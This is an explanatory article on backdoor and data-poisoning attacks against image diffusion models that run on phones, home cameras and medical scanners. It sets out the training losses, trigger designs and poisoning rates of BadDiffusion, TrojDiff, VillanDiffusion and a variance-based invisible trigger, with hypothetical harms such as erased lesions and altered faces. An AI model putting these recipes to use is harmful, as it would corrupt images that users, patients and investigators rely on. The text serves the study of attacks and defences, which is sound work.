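# Backdoors and Data Poisoning in Diffusion Models on Phones, Home Devices and Medical Hardware

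## What are diffusion models, backdoors and data poisoning?

A diffusion model is a program that learns from examples, usually images, and then produces new ones of the same kind. It starts from random noise and removes that noise in small steps until a picture remains. It can also fill in the missing part of a photograph or sharpen a blurred one. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has built into a model and that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. Otherwise the model works as its users expect. Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in a model's training data, and it is one of several ways to create a backdoor. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) was the first study of backdoors in diffusion models and introduced an attack called BadDiffusion.

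### From noise to image

Training begins by spoiling good images. The trainer takes a training image $x_0$ and mixes in Gaussian noise, which is a separate random number from a bell curve for every pixel value, over $T$ steps. $T$ is often 1,000. A schedule of numbers $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the image survives each step. Nobody has to run the steps one at a time, because, as Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, set out, the noisy image at any step $t$ follows directly from the original:

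$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the noise and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$ values up to step $t$. As $t$ increases, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from close to 1 towards 0. When $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is 0.81, the mixture is 0.9 times the image plus about 0.44 times the noise. When $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is 0.01, the image is multiplied by only 0.1 and the picture looks like static. This is the forward process, and it involves no learning.

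The learning happens in the denoiser, a neural network that receives $x_t$ and the step number and returns an estimate $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ of the noise in the mixture ($\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts). For each training step the trainer picks an image, a random $t$ and fresh noise, combines them by the formula above, and shifts the weights slightly so as to reduce the loss:

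$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The loss is the average squared difference between the noise added and the noise the denoiser predicted. It has no term for what the pictures show. BadDiffusion exploits the fact that a trainer can supply a second set of noisy inputs, with different correct answers, and the network will learn both sets.

To make a new image, a procedure called the sampler runs the other way. It draws starting noise $x_T$, applies the denoiser, removes a portion of the predicted noise, and repeats. In the original sampler, DDPM (short for denoising diffusion probabilistic model), one step is

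$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - c_t\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z$$

where $c_t = (1-\alpha_t)/\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}$ sets how much of the predicted noise comes off, $z$ is a little fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its size. DDPM has to pass through every step in order, which is slow. A later sampler, DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit model), solves the forward formula for $x_0$ to get a rough guess at the finished image, then mixes that guess with the predicted noise at the level of a much earlier step. It can skip most of the sequence this way, at some cost in quality. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, point out that the change needs no retraining, since both samplers use the same denoiser.

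In its usual form, DDIM adds no fresh noise while producing an image, so the starting noise and the prompt, if there is one, fully determine the result. Image apps generate the starting noise automatically and users never see it, so it is a convenient place for an attacker to put a trigger.

### Text-to-image models and their smaller versions

A model that generates pictures from a written prompt has three main parts. The text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers. The denoiser does the work described above, but in models such as Stable Diffusion it works on a compressed representation of the picture, called the latent, which takes much less computation to process than full-size pixels. The image decoder then expands the finished latent into a picture. The prompt reaches the denoiser through cross-attention layers, which compare each region of the unfinished picture with each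 piece of the encoded prompt and pass on information from the pieces that match best. Wei and colleagues give the same training loss as above for this arrangement, with the encoded prompt as an extra input.

An attacker does not need to change all three parts. *TooBad* (2026) reports that some attacks change only the text encoder and leave the diffusion model untouched, so a generator can be backdoored even if its denoiser is clean. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) describes another attack, EvilEdit, which rewrites a small number of cross-attention weights with no training and no data.

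Developers share these models as checkpoints, files of trained weights that others can download and build on. They also share adapters, small files that change the style or subject of a model's output without replacing the model. The common type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. If a layer of the original model holds a 1,000 by 1,000 grid of weights, or a million numbers, a LoRA file might hold a 1,000 by 8 grid and an 8 by 1,000 grid, or 16,000 numbers in total. The software multiplies the two small grids together and adds the result to the original weights.

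Two further operations make a model fit a phone. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which introduces a rounding error in nearly every weight. A billion weights take two gigabytes at 16 bits each and half a gigabyte at 4. Distillation trains a smaller or faster model to imitate a larger one. A distilled diffusion model often learns to do in a few sampling steps what the original does in dozens. The device usually doesn't perform either operation itself. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the normal route as training the model elsewhere, potentially on a large server, then compressing it and delivering it to the device.

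### Backdoor, jailbreak or mistake?

In one demonstration, Chou and colleagues added a backdoor to a public face-generating model by training it further. The model still produced faces from ordinary starting noise. When they added a pattern in the shape of eyeglasses to the noise, it produced a picture of a cat, whatever the rest of the noise looked like. The eyeglasses are the trigger, and the cat is the target, the output the attacker wants. The researchers used a cat as a harmless substitute for the offensive image a real attacker might choose. In other attacks, the trigger is a word in the prompt, and the target can be a whole class of pictures instead of a single one.

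In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) include rarity in their definition of a good trigger, because a trigger that appeared in normal use would harm the model's performance and arouse suspicion. They also observe that a backdoor attack requires someone to plant the behaviour during training and someone to present the trigger later. The second requirement deserves more attention than it gets. An unsuspecting user can type a trigger word, but only someone with access to the software that draws the starting noise can insert a pattern into it, and that access is hard to get on a locked phone.

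Unlike a backdoor, a jailbreak works on a model that nobody has tampered with. A user words a prompt or alters an input image to get around the restrictions on the model's output. An ordinary error, such as a hand with six fingers or a misread prompt, needs no attacker, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws like inaccuracy from their scope for that reason. One bad picture is rarely enough to tell which of these has occurred. It is better evidence of a backdoor if the same target appears whenever the trigger is present and an untampered copy of the model does not produce it.

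### Where the attacker stands

The most powerful attacker controls training, choosing the data and the loss, and then publishes the trained model for others to download. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of language-model agents, describes how anyone can upload weights or adapters to a public repository, and how users adopt them based on reported benchmark scores without inspecting them. Chou and colleagues similarly assume that a diffusion model user downloads a checkpoint, measures its image quality, and accepts it if the quality matches the description.

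A weaker attacker can only place data, for instance by posting captioned pictures where a developer's software will collect them. *Ten years after ImageNet* explains that this is feasible because developers scrape the web for the large datasets they need, and outsiders can slip material into the training set if nobody screens it. The crude version pairs pictures with captions that do not fit them. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* contrasts this with "clean-label" poisoning, which avoids the mismatch and so is harder for a reviewer to notice.

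The literature does not always distinguish clearly between these two attackers. *Backdoor Sentinel* classes BadDiffusion as data poisoning, but BadDiffusion changes the training loss as well as the data, which nobody can do by posting pictures online. Its success is therefore evidence of what malicious publishers can do, and much weaker evidence of what people who can only contribute data can do. Poisoning can also be used to make a model worse overall instead of planting a backdoor, and EvilEdit shows that a backdoor can exist without any poisoned data.

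Other attackers alter the stored weights, the weights in memory, or the software around them after training has finished. Vassilev and colleagues list the random number generator as one target. It matters more for diffusion models than for most others because it supplies their starting noise, so an attacker who controls it could insert a noise trigger on every run. Model files can also carry ordinary malware. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an incident on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, known as nullifAI, that exploited a file format able to run code on loading. Scanners can look for such code, but a backdoor in the weights gives them no suspicious instructions to find because it consists only of numbers.

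### Measuring attacks and image quality

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered runs that produce the target. In *Concealed Backdoor Attack on Diffusion Models for Smart Devices*, Li, Tan and colleagues measure it by running a classifier on the generated images and counting how many it assigns to the target class, so the result depends on the classifier. ASR also needs to be compared with a baseline. One of their targets is "horse" in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes. A clean model should produce a horse in about one run out of ten, so an ASR of 90% would be a rise from about 10%. When the target is one fixed picture, researchers often report the average squared pixel difference between the output and that picture instead.

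FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures image quality when no trigger is present. The evaluator runs a set of real images and a set of generated ones through a standard image-recognition network and records the network's internal feature values for each picture. For each set the evaluator then computes the mean $\mu$ of those values and their covariance $\Sigma$, which captures how the features vary together. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated,

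$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Two sets with the same means and covariances score zero, and lower is better.

A low FID does not indicate whether a model has a backdoor, because every generated image used to calculate it starts from ordinary random noise, which will practically never contain the trigger by accident. Chou and colleagues started from a clean face model with an FID of 8.43, and their backdoored versions scored better, between 7.25 and 7.51. The extra training, rather than the backdoor itself, may well explain the improvement. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues report FIDs of 4.67 to 4.99 for their backdoored models and 4.74 for the clean one, with attack success rates from 83% to 95%.

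A high FID is also weak evidence of an attack, because many ordinary faults can ruin a model's images. A clumsy attack can ruin them too. In one extreme setting, with 90% of the training data poisoned, Chou and colleagues saw FID rise from 14.83 to 52.92.

### Why devices get special attention

Researchers give three reasons for concern about edge devices, such as phones, home cameras and portable scanners that run models locally. First, their users depend on checkpoints trained by others, which Li and colleagues say gives attackers an opportunity. Second, the devices lack the computing power, memory and battery to retrain a suspect model, and Tsiatsikas and colleagues add that they have few resources for checking inputs or detecting an attack in progress. Third, their models may be trained on poisoned data, which Truong and colleagues warn may already be in large open datasets, and the weights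 may be altered later, since people install apps from third-party stores and can modify them after installation. Downloaded checkpoints and poisoned datasets threaten workstations just as much, so edge devices differ mainly in their limited computing power and in storing the model file where anyone who holds or controls the hardware can reach it. Direct evidence is limited. Li and colleagues wrote about smart devices but ran all their experiments on a desktop graphics card, and Tsiatsikas and colleagues class only two of the 17 attack studies they reviewed as attacks on a model's integrity.

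## Which devices run diffusion models, and what could go wrong there?

Phones can already run diffusion models without a server. In 2026, teams at Snap, Samsung, ByteDance and HSW Group each described a text-to-image model that produces a picture on a recent phone within seconds. Three of the four teams built denoisers with about 0.4 billion weights. The denoiser in FLUX.1-Schnell, the server model Samsung's team started from, has 12 billion weights.

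### What phones can run

*SnapGen++* (Hu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), from Snap, trains a large network whose narrower slices also work as models on their own. The slices have 0.3 billion weights for cheap Android phones and 0.4 billion for expensive phones, and the full network has 1.6 billion. Samsung's *NanoFLUX* (Chavhan, Chadwick and colleagues, 2026) reduces FLUX.1-Schnell from 17 billion weights, including text encoders, to 2.4 billion. ByteDance's *DreamLite* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) edits photographs as well as generating pictures. HSW Group's model, described in the *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026), takes prompts in Chinese, including classical poems. The times below come from these developers, except for two rows from *MoI-Bench* (Feng, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that ran DreamLite again on other phones. NanoFLUX makes 512 by 512 pixel pictures in ten steps,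 and the others make 1,024 by 1,024 pixel pictures in four.

| Model | Denoiser weights | Precision of denoiser | Phone | Seconds per image | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGen++ (small) | 0.4 billion | unstated | iPhone 16 Pro Max | 1.8 | Hu and colleagues |
| SnapGen++ (full) | 1.6 billion | 4.3 bits on average | iPhone 16 Pro Max | 6.7 | Hu and colleagues |
| NanoFLUX | 2 billion | unstated | Galaxy S25 Ultra | 2.5 | Chavhan and colleagues |
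| DreamLite | 0.39 billion | 8 bits | Xiaomi 14 | under 1, without prompt encoding | Feng, Wei and colleagues |
| DreamLite | 0.39 billion | 16 bits | iPhone 17 Pro | 3.5 | Feng, Rao and colleagues |
| DreamLite | 0.39 billion | 16 bits | Xiaomi 15 Pro | 26.4 | Feng, Rao and colleagues |
| JuZhou 1.0 | 0.385 billion | 8 bits | Xiaomi 17 Pro Max | 2.9, or 4.5 with prompt rewriting | *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* |
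| JuZhou 1.0 | 0.385 billion | 16 bits | iPhone 15 Pro | 4.25 | *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* |

These times are not directly comparable because the developers timed different parts of the process. DreamLite's text encoder has two billion weights and slows a phone down badly, so Feng, Wei and colleagues encoded common prompts in advance and stored the results. Their time of under a second excludes this encoding. The 1.8 seconds for the small SnapGen++ include four denoiser steps at 0.36 seconds each, 0.12 seconds for the image decoder and some overhead. The breakdown does not list Gemma 3, a language model with four billion weights that also encodes prompts in Snap's design. JuZhou's 4.5 seconds cover the time from a typed poem to a finished picture.

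Feng, Rao and colleagues timed the whole process under one set of conditions, with the text encoder at 4 bits and nearly everything else at 16. They averaged the times across 150 generation tasks and 898 editing tasks. A competing model, Mobile-O, took 4.1 seconds on the iPhone and 12.7 on the Xiaomi, so DreamLite was slightly faster on one phone and half as fast on the other. Kailai Feng is the first author of both the DreamLite paper and the benchmark, but these results don't particularly favor DreamLite.

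On the Xiaomi 15 Pro, DreamLite's denoiser alone took 14.5 seconds. The developers' 8-bit version took 0.42 seconds for the same four steps on an older Xiaomi. Halving the number of bits cannot plausibly explain a 35-fold difference, so much of it probably comes from how well each version used the neural processor, the part of a phone's chip designed for this kind of arithmetic. The difference also matters for defence, because at the benchmark's speeds, checking DreamLite by generating 1,000 test pictures would take about an hour on the iPhone and more than seven hours on the Xiaomi.

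Older phones are slower still. JuZhou takes 12.7 seconds on a Redmi K60, and one step of the small SnapGen++ takes 1.4 seconds on a Galaxy S23, four times as long as on the iPhone 16 Pro Max. Video is at the limit of what a phone can do. In *HeteroVDiff*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) split a video model between the neural processor and the graphics processor of a Galaxy S25, and the phone finished a 49-frame clip about every 11 minutes. They point out that a larger video model, Wan2.2, needs 28 gigabytes even at 8 bits per weight, but the phone had less than 11 gigabytes of usable memory.

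### Products, prototypes and the cloud

Most of these systems are prototypes. Snap's team made a demonstration app, and the Samsung and ByteDance teams reported measurements on phones. But HSW Group released its poetry-to-picture app to the public.

The clearest mass-market example is the zoom on Google's Pixel 10 Pro. Google's online store describes it as using the first diffusion model ever to run in the Pixel Camera, and the company's largest camera model so far. According to Google's launch announcement, *Powerful and proactive*, the feature works at up to 100 times zoom and uses a generative model to "recover and refine intricate details". The evidence for the model's size is less direct and comes from a podcast with Jesse Seed, a product manager in Google's chip group, which the company presented in *Listen to a podcast deep dive* (2025). Hillary Keverenge, who covered the episode for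 the website PiunikaWeb, gives a figure of nearly a billion weights. She adds that early versions took over 100 seconds per shot and that the finished one takes only seconds. If the reported size is right, a diffusion model more than twice the size of DreamLite's denoiser already processes people's photographs.

Apple runs its newest image model on servers rather than on users' devices. The model powers the 2026 version of Image Playground, an app for creating and editing pictures, and Apple lists it among those that run on Private Cloud Compute, its server system for AI requests. MacRumors' *Apple Revamps Image Playground With Photorealistic Generation and New Editing Tools* reports that the new model lets the app produce photorealistic pictures for the first time.

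Quality is one reason to use a server. On the benchmark by Feng, Rao and colleagues, which scores pictures from 0 to 1, DreamLite reached 0.60 on the iPhone, while OpenAI's server model GPT Image 2 reached 0.97. The gap varies greatly by task. DreamLite scored 0.93 at restyling a photograph, close to the 0.97 of FLUX.2 [klein], an open model with about three times as many weights in total. It scored 0.03 at replacing text in a picture. The researchers suggest that future apps could send difficult requests to the cloud and handle easy ones on the phone. A user of such an app might not know which model made a suspicious picture.

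Someone who controls only a phone cannot access weights kept on a server. But a backdoor introduced into a server model before release would reach every user of the service at once. The company could withdraw that model in one step, whereas copies on phones stay in use until each phone receives an update.

Claims about other kinds of device need more care. Li and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that consumer devices increasingly include diffusion models. They cited three works which, judging by their titles, are one about vehicles, one about a smart insole and an editorial. That is much weaker support than a timed run on a named phone. The phone measurements don't show whether other devices can run diffusion models, because a model for an insole's pressure readings would handle a short list of numbers instead of a million pixels and could be far smaller than an image generator.

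### How the weights reach the phone

The path usually begins with somebody else's model. To shrink FLUX.1-Schnell, Chavhan and colleagues first removed a third of its attention heads, the parallel units with which a layer compares parts of the picture and the prompt. They kept the first 16 of 24, which meant copying a 2,048 by 2,048 corner out of each 3,072 by 3,072 grid of weights. They then distilled the original network, the teacher, into the smaller one, the student, with this loss:

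$$L_{\text{distill}} = \lVert f_S(x_t,t,p) - f_T(x_t,t,p)\rVert^2$$

Here $f_S$ is the student's prediction and $f_T$ is the teacher's, for the same noisy picture $x_t$, step $t$ and prompt $p$. In distillation the correct answer comes from the teacher instead of the data, as it would in ordinary training, so the student learns the teacher's faults as well as its skills, at least on the inputs the developers use. The team repeated the procedure with narrower heads and then merged a run of 15 similar layers into one.

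Chavhan and colleagues also used the teacher, FLUX.1-Schnell, to generate the training pictures, one for each prompt they took from a subset of LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. A poisoned photograph in LAION therefore could not enter their training set directly, but a backdoor in FLUX.1-Schnell could have affected both the training pictures and the outputs that the student had to match. JuZhou's developers likewise generated nine million training pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and another 1.8 million with Qwen-Image-2512.

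Teams that train their own denoiser still rely on outside models and data. Hu and colleagues used Qwen-Image, a server model with 20 billion weights, as their teacher. DreamLite uses a text encoder from Alibaba's Qwen family and a tiny image encoder and decoder that a developer known as Madebyollin shared on GitHub. Its developers took 14.8 million of their 20 million generation examples from LAION and similar collections. They filtered for high resolution and good captions, but poisoned examples can pass both filters.

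Parts borrowed from other developers can take up most of a model's storage. In the benchmark's iPhone version of DreamLite, the text encoder, which comes from another company, takes up 1,713 of 2,463 megabytes (about 70%), even at 4 bits per weight. The denoiser takes up only 745 megabytes. An attacker can backdoor a generator through its text encoder alone, so a check that covers only the denoiser would miss a backdoor in the largest part of the file.

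After training, developers reduce the number of sampling steps, again by distillation. JuZhou goes from 28 steps to four. They often then quantize the model. Hu and colleagues quantized their largest model by sorting each layer's weights into 16 groups of similar values and replacing each weight with the centre of its group, so that 4 bits were enough to record which group it belonged to. They also quantized each layer on its own to see how much its output changed, and used 8 bits per weight for the most sensitive layers. Finally, they froze the quantized weights and retrained the few remaining numbers, such as biases, for several thousand rounds. At an average of 4.3 bits each, the 1.6 billion weights take about 0.9 gigabytes.

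The model then needs converting for a particular chip. According to the *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report*, the developers prepare separate denoiser and decoder files for each Snapdragon chip they support. The Android app identifies the phone's chip, downloads the matching files from cloud storage into its own private folder, and loads them from there. After that, the app works offline.

The model file on the phone differs from the trained checkpoint, so testing the checkpoint does not cover it. A careful tester would have to examine the version for each chip. The weights are also downloaded separately from the app, so anyone who could alter the files on the storage host could change what new users' phones generate without updating the app.

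The software around the model affects which triggers an attacker can use. DreamLite's phone version offers only prompts that the developer encoded in advance, so users can't type a trigger word. JuZhou's Android app passes each poem through a small language model that rewrites it as a list of visual keywords, which might remove a trigger word before it reaches the image model. An attacker who controlled the rewriting model could make it add a trigger to any user's prompt.

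### What a backdoor could do on each device

The cases below are scenarios. They follow from how the software works and do not describe real incidents.

On a phone, the simplest harm is an unwanted picture. Suppose a sticker app uses a backdoored model whose trigger is the name of a particular school and whose target is an obscene image. A pupil who asks for a sticker of the school's football team gets the obscene image instead. This would be upsetting, and damaging for the app's developer, but people would notice it immediately and complain. An advertiser might prefer a less conspicuous backdoor, such as one that puts a company's logo on the cup whenever a prompt mentions coffee. Users could easily assume that the logo came from advertisements in the model's training data. But such a common trigger makes the backdoor easier to detect, because anyone with a clean copy of the model could generate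 a hundred pictures of coffee with each version and count the logos.

A home camera raises a different problem, because people treat its pictures as a record of what happened. A camera might use a diffusion model to sharpen a blurred still of someone at the front door. If the model's publisher had trained it to change the face of anyone near a certain printed pattern, a burglar could wear a cap with that pattern. The owner would then give the police the sharpened picture, and they would look for the wrong person. The burglar would not need access to the camera on the day. The attack could easily fail, however, because the pattern would have to remain recognisable at a distance, in poor light and after the camera had compressed the picture.

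Diffusion models can also change faces without any attack. Android Authority showed eight versions of the same person produced by a single diffusion upscaling method, with small random differences in the eyes, eyebrows, hairline and shape of the face. A backdoor could therefore be mistaken for an ordinary error. The best protection is to keep the original frame, which is blurry but contains nothing the model invented. Investigators could then sharpen it with other software and check whether the same face appears.

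A restored medical scan has the most serious potential consequences, because a doctor may base a decision on one small detail. Scanners can save time by taking fewer measurements than the picture has pixels, and a diffusion model can fill in the rest. If $x$ is the true image, $A$ the scanner's measuring process and $n$ the noise, the scanner records

$$y = Ax + n$$

A common way to recover the image is to alternate between a denoising step, which gives a guess $\hat{x}$, and a correction that moves the guess closer to the measurements:

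$$x \leftarrow \hat{x} - \lambda A^{\top}(A\hat{x} - y)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. When the guess agrees with the measurements, the bracket is zero and nothing changes.

If a scanner records only the sum of two neighbouring pixels, and that sum is 10, the pixels could be 9 and 1, which would look like a bright spot, or 5 and 5, which would look like even tissue. Both pairs agree with the measurement, so the correction changes neither, and the result depends entirely on the denoiser. When its trigger was present, a backdoored denoiser could output 5 and 5 to erase a small lesion, or 9 and 1 to invent one. A patient might then go home without treatment or have an unnecessary biopsy. A large lesion would be harder to fake because it affects many measurements, unless the software applied the correction only weakly or the attacker had also altered the correction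 code.

The attacker would also have to deliver the trigger. Nobody types a prompt into these scanners, so the trigger would have to be in the starting noise, the raw measurements or something visible on the scan. Putting it in the noise or the measurements requires access to the machine's software or data. Portable scanners would be more exposed if they took fewer or noisier measurements, because more of the image would then depend on the denoiser. A clinic that relied on a portable scanner might also have no second machine for comparison.

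Standard quality scores would be unlikely to reveal the change. A lesion of 10 by 10 pixels covers about 0.15% of a 256 by 256 image, so erasing it would barely affect the average error over the whole image. A better check would be to reconstruct the image from the same measurements with a conventional method that uses no trained network. The result might be less sharp, but a lesion that appeared in only one version would be a good reason to repeat the scan. This check is possible only if the scanner keeps its raw measurements.

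## How is a backdoor trained into the noise a model starts from?

An attacker who controls training teaches the denoiser a second task, which is to turn starting noise that contains the trigger into the target.

### BadDiffusion's second route

In normal training, the noisy picture at step $t$ contains only an image and noise. For a chosen share of the examples, Chou and colleagues put the target $y$ in place of the image and mixed in a third ingredient, $r$:

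$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,y + (1-\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t})\,r + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $r$ is a training picture with the trigger, such as a pair of eyeglasses, stamped on it. When $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is 0.81, the mixture contains 0.9 of the target and 0.1 of $r$. When $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is 0.01, it contains 0.1 of the target and 0.9 of $r$, plus noise at almost full strength. Running the sequence backwards therefore leads from a noisy trigger to the target.

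The denoiser now has to remove $r$ as well as the noise, so the attacker changes the correct answer too. After some algebra, the loss for a poisoned example is

$$L_p = \left\lVert\, \varepsilon + \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\,r - \varepsilon_\theta(x'_t,t) \right\rVert^2$$

If the network produces this output, each DDPM step removes just enough of $r$ to leave the amount that belongs at step $t-1$. By the end, $r$ is gone and the target remains. Training on clean examples still uses the ordinary loss. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to the starting noise and runs the standard DDPM sampler.

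The attack takes little compute. Chou and colleagues trained a public CIFAR-10 model from Google for 50 more epochs, or passes through the data, compared with 400 to train a backdoored model from scratch. With 50,000 pictures and 128 per update, 50 epochs is about 19,500 updates. *TooBad* puts a comparable 50-epoch run at roughly two hours on a workstation graphics card.

Pin-Yu Chen, who worked on BadDiffusion, says in IBM Research's *AI diffusion models can be tricked into generating manipulated images* that an attacker needs the trained model but not its original training data. The BadDiffusion experiments are a weak test of this, because the researchers fine-tuned each model on the same public dataset it was first trained on.

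Chou and colleagues conclude that poisoning 5% of the examples is enough in most cases, but their figures for fine-tuned models suggest about 10%. They scored each triggered output's similarity to the target, with 1 meaning identical. At 5% poisoning, none of the ten combinations of trigger and target scored above 0.66, and at 10% all of them scored above 0.9. They also report that 10 epochs can be enough, but in their example, with a hat as the target and 20% poisoning, the score was 0.61 after 10 epochs and 0.97 after 20.

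### More targets and more samplers

Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, blended a whole picture $\delta$, such as Hello Kitty, into the starting noise:

$$x_T = (1-\gamma)\,\delta + \gamma\,\varepsilon$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.6, for example, the start is 40% picture and 60% noise, and the variance of the noise (its average squared distance from the mean) falls from 1 to 0.36. Chen and colleagues also tried a small patch, such as a white square in one corner. Their targets included a single picture, a class from the model's own training data and a class from a different dataset. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they reached attack success rates of up to 96.9% for a class of faces and always exceeded 98% for classes from outside the training data.

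TrojDiff needs more access than BadDiffusion does. Its sampling formulas contain the trigger and $\gamma$, so the attacker has to replace the sampler as well as mark the noise. On a phone, that means changing the app's code.

BadDiffusion does not change the sampler, but it works poorly with DDIM. With a stop sign as both trigger and target and 10% of the data poisoned, the average squared error between output and target was 0.009 with DDPM and 0.128 with DDIM. A clean model, which was not trained to produce the target, scored 0.148. In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) traced the failure to DDIM's lack of randomness. DDIM is deterministic and gives the network's prediction half the weight it gets in a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step. A network trained with BadDiffusion's loss therefore removes only about half of the trigger that DDIM needs it to remove at each step.

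VillanDiffusion fixes this by doubling the $r$ term in the loss when the attacker expects a deterministic sampler. Chou and colleagues tested nine sampler settings on CIFAR-10 and found that poisoning about 10% of the data was enough. On 256 by 256 pixel faces they needed 20%, and the FID of ordinary pictures rose by 25% to 85%, a loss of quality that a careful user might notice. The change made the attack more practical on phones, where DDPM's 1,000 steps take too long. But VillanDiffusion covers samplers that work on an existing model without retraining, while the phone models that finish in four steps rely on distillation.

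### A trigger with no pattern

Li and colleagues wanted a trigger that nobody could see. Their attack, InvisibleDiffusion, mixes ordinary noise $\varepsilon$ with a trigger $\phi$ that is also noise:

$$\lambda\phi + (1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the trigger's share. The loss has two parts, one for clean pictures $x_0$ and one for pictures $y$ from the target class:

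$$L_{\text{clean}} = \left\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\varepsilon,\; t\right)\right\rVert^2$$

$$L_{\text{poisoned}} = \left\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,y + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,[\lambda\phi + (1-\lambda)\varepsilon],\; t\right)\right\rVert^2$$

In one version of the attack, $\phi$ is a picture of random noise that the attacker generates once and reuses. The mixture is then the same as TrojDiff's, with $\lambda$ in place of $1-\gamma$. Unlike Hello Kitty, this picture can't be seen in the starting noise.

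The other version is more original. The attacker draws a new $\phi$ every time, so no pattern repeats from run to run. The variances of independent noises add up, so the mixture has variance

$$\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2 = 2\lambda^2 - 2\lambda + 1$$

Ordinary starting noise has a variance of 1. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 reduces the variance to 0.5, and this reduction is the entire trigger. An attacker could get the same result by multiplying ordinary noise by 0.71. The denoiser can recognise the change because it receives the step number along with the noisy picture, and the picture contains less noise than it should at that step.

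Li and colleagues fine-tuned existing models for 100,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The targets were horses in CIFAR-10, smiling faces with heavy makeup and slightly open mouths in CelebA, and handwritten eights from a third dataset. Their tables also include results for TrojDiff, but only for targets from the model's own training data.

| Training data and sampler | Target | ASR, reduced variance | ASR, fixed noise picture | ASR, TrojDiff | FID, reduced variance | FID, clean model |
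|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DDPM | horse | 83.2% | 90.1% | 90.8% | 4.88 | 4.74 |
| CIFAR-10, DDPM | digit 8 | 95.2% | 93.1% | not given | 4.99 | 4.74 |
| CIFAR-10, DDIM | horse | 82.6% | 86.5% | 88.1% | 4.26 | 4.20 |
| CIFAR-10, DDIM | digit 8 | 90.4% | 85.4% | not given | 4.86 | 4.20 |
| CelebA, DDPM | face | 87.7% | 90.8% | 91.6% | 14.02 | 13.44 |
| CelebA, DDPM | digit 8 | 95.8% | 93.8% | not given | 14.23 | 13.44 |
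| CelebA, DDIM | face | 85.6% | 88.5% | 88.4% | 13.74 | 13.77 |
| CelebA, DDIM | digit 8 | 95.0% | 91.0% | not given | 13.15 | 13.77 |

The reduced-variance trigger succeeds 3 to 8 percentage points less often than TrojDiff for horses and faces. The FIDs of ordinary pictures barely change. The results for the digit are the most convincing, because a clean model of animals or faces would almost never draw an eight.

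However, many of those eights don't closely resemble real ones. Li and colleagues also measured how many outputs fall within the range of real examples of the target. For eights from the CIFAR-10 model, the share was 56% with DDPM and 45% with DDIM. They take these low shares as a sign of variety, but outputs outside that range could equally be distorted, even if a classifier accepts them as eights.

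The paper's results tables are a better guide than its introduction, which gives a success rate of 84.70% on CelebA. That number is not in the tables, and it matches the attack precision that Chen and colleagues report for TrojDiff in the introduction to their paper.

Training takes longer than for BadDiffusion. The success rate for horses was 0% after 20,000 steps and 77.5% after 50,000. The 0% is odd because about one in ten ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures should be a horse. The half-trained model probably turned the triggered noise into spoiled images instead of ordinary ones.

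Li and colleagues ran the tests on a desktop graphics card, an NVIDIA 3090 Ti, but argue that CIFAR-10 and CelebA are adequate substitutes for the images consumer devices handle. However, CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, far smaller than those that phone models produce. It is still unknown whether this attack's change in variance would survive compression and distillation.

### Why an even mix works best

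Li and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$ and got the best results at 0.5. A short calculation suggests why. Call the mixed noise $n$, so that $n = \lambda\phi + (1-\lambda)\varepsilon$, and suppose the network has already worked out which target picture is in the mixture. It can then isolate $n$, but it can't separate $\varepsilon$ from $\phi$, because both are random. The loss nevertheless asks it for $\varepsilon$ alone. The answer with the lowest average squared error is

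$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \frac{1-\lambda}{2\lambda^2 - 2\lambda + 1}\,n$$

The numerator measures how strongly $\varepsilon$ and $n$ vary together, and the denominator is the variance of $n$. A standard sampler subtracts the network's output as if it were all the noise, so the picture comes out right only if the fraction equals 1. Setting it to 1 gives $2\lambda^2 = \lambda$, so $\lambda$ must be 0.5 or 0, and 0 means there is no trigger.

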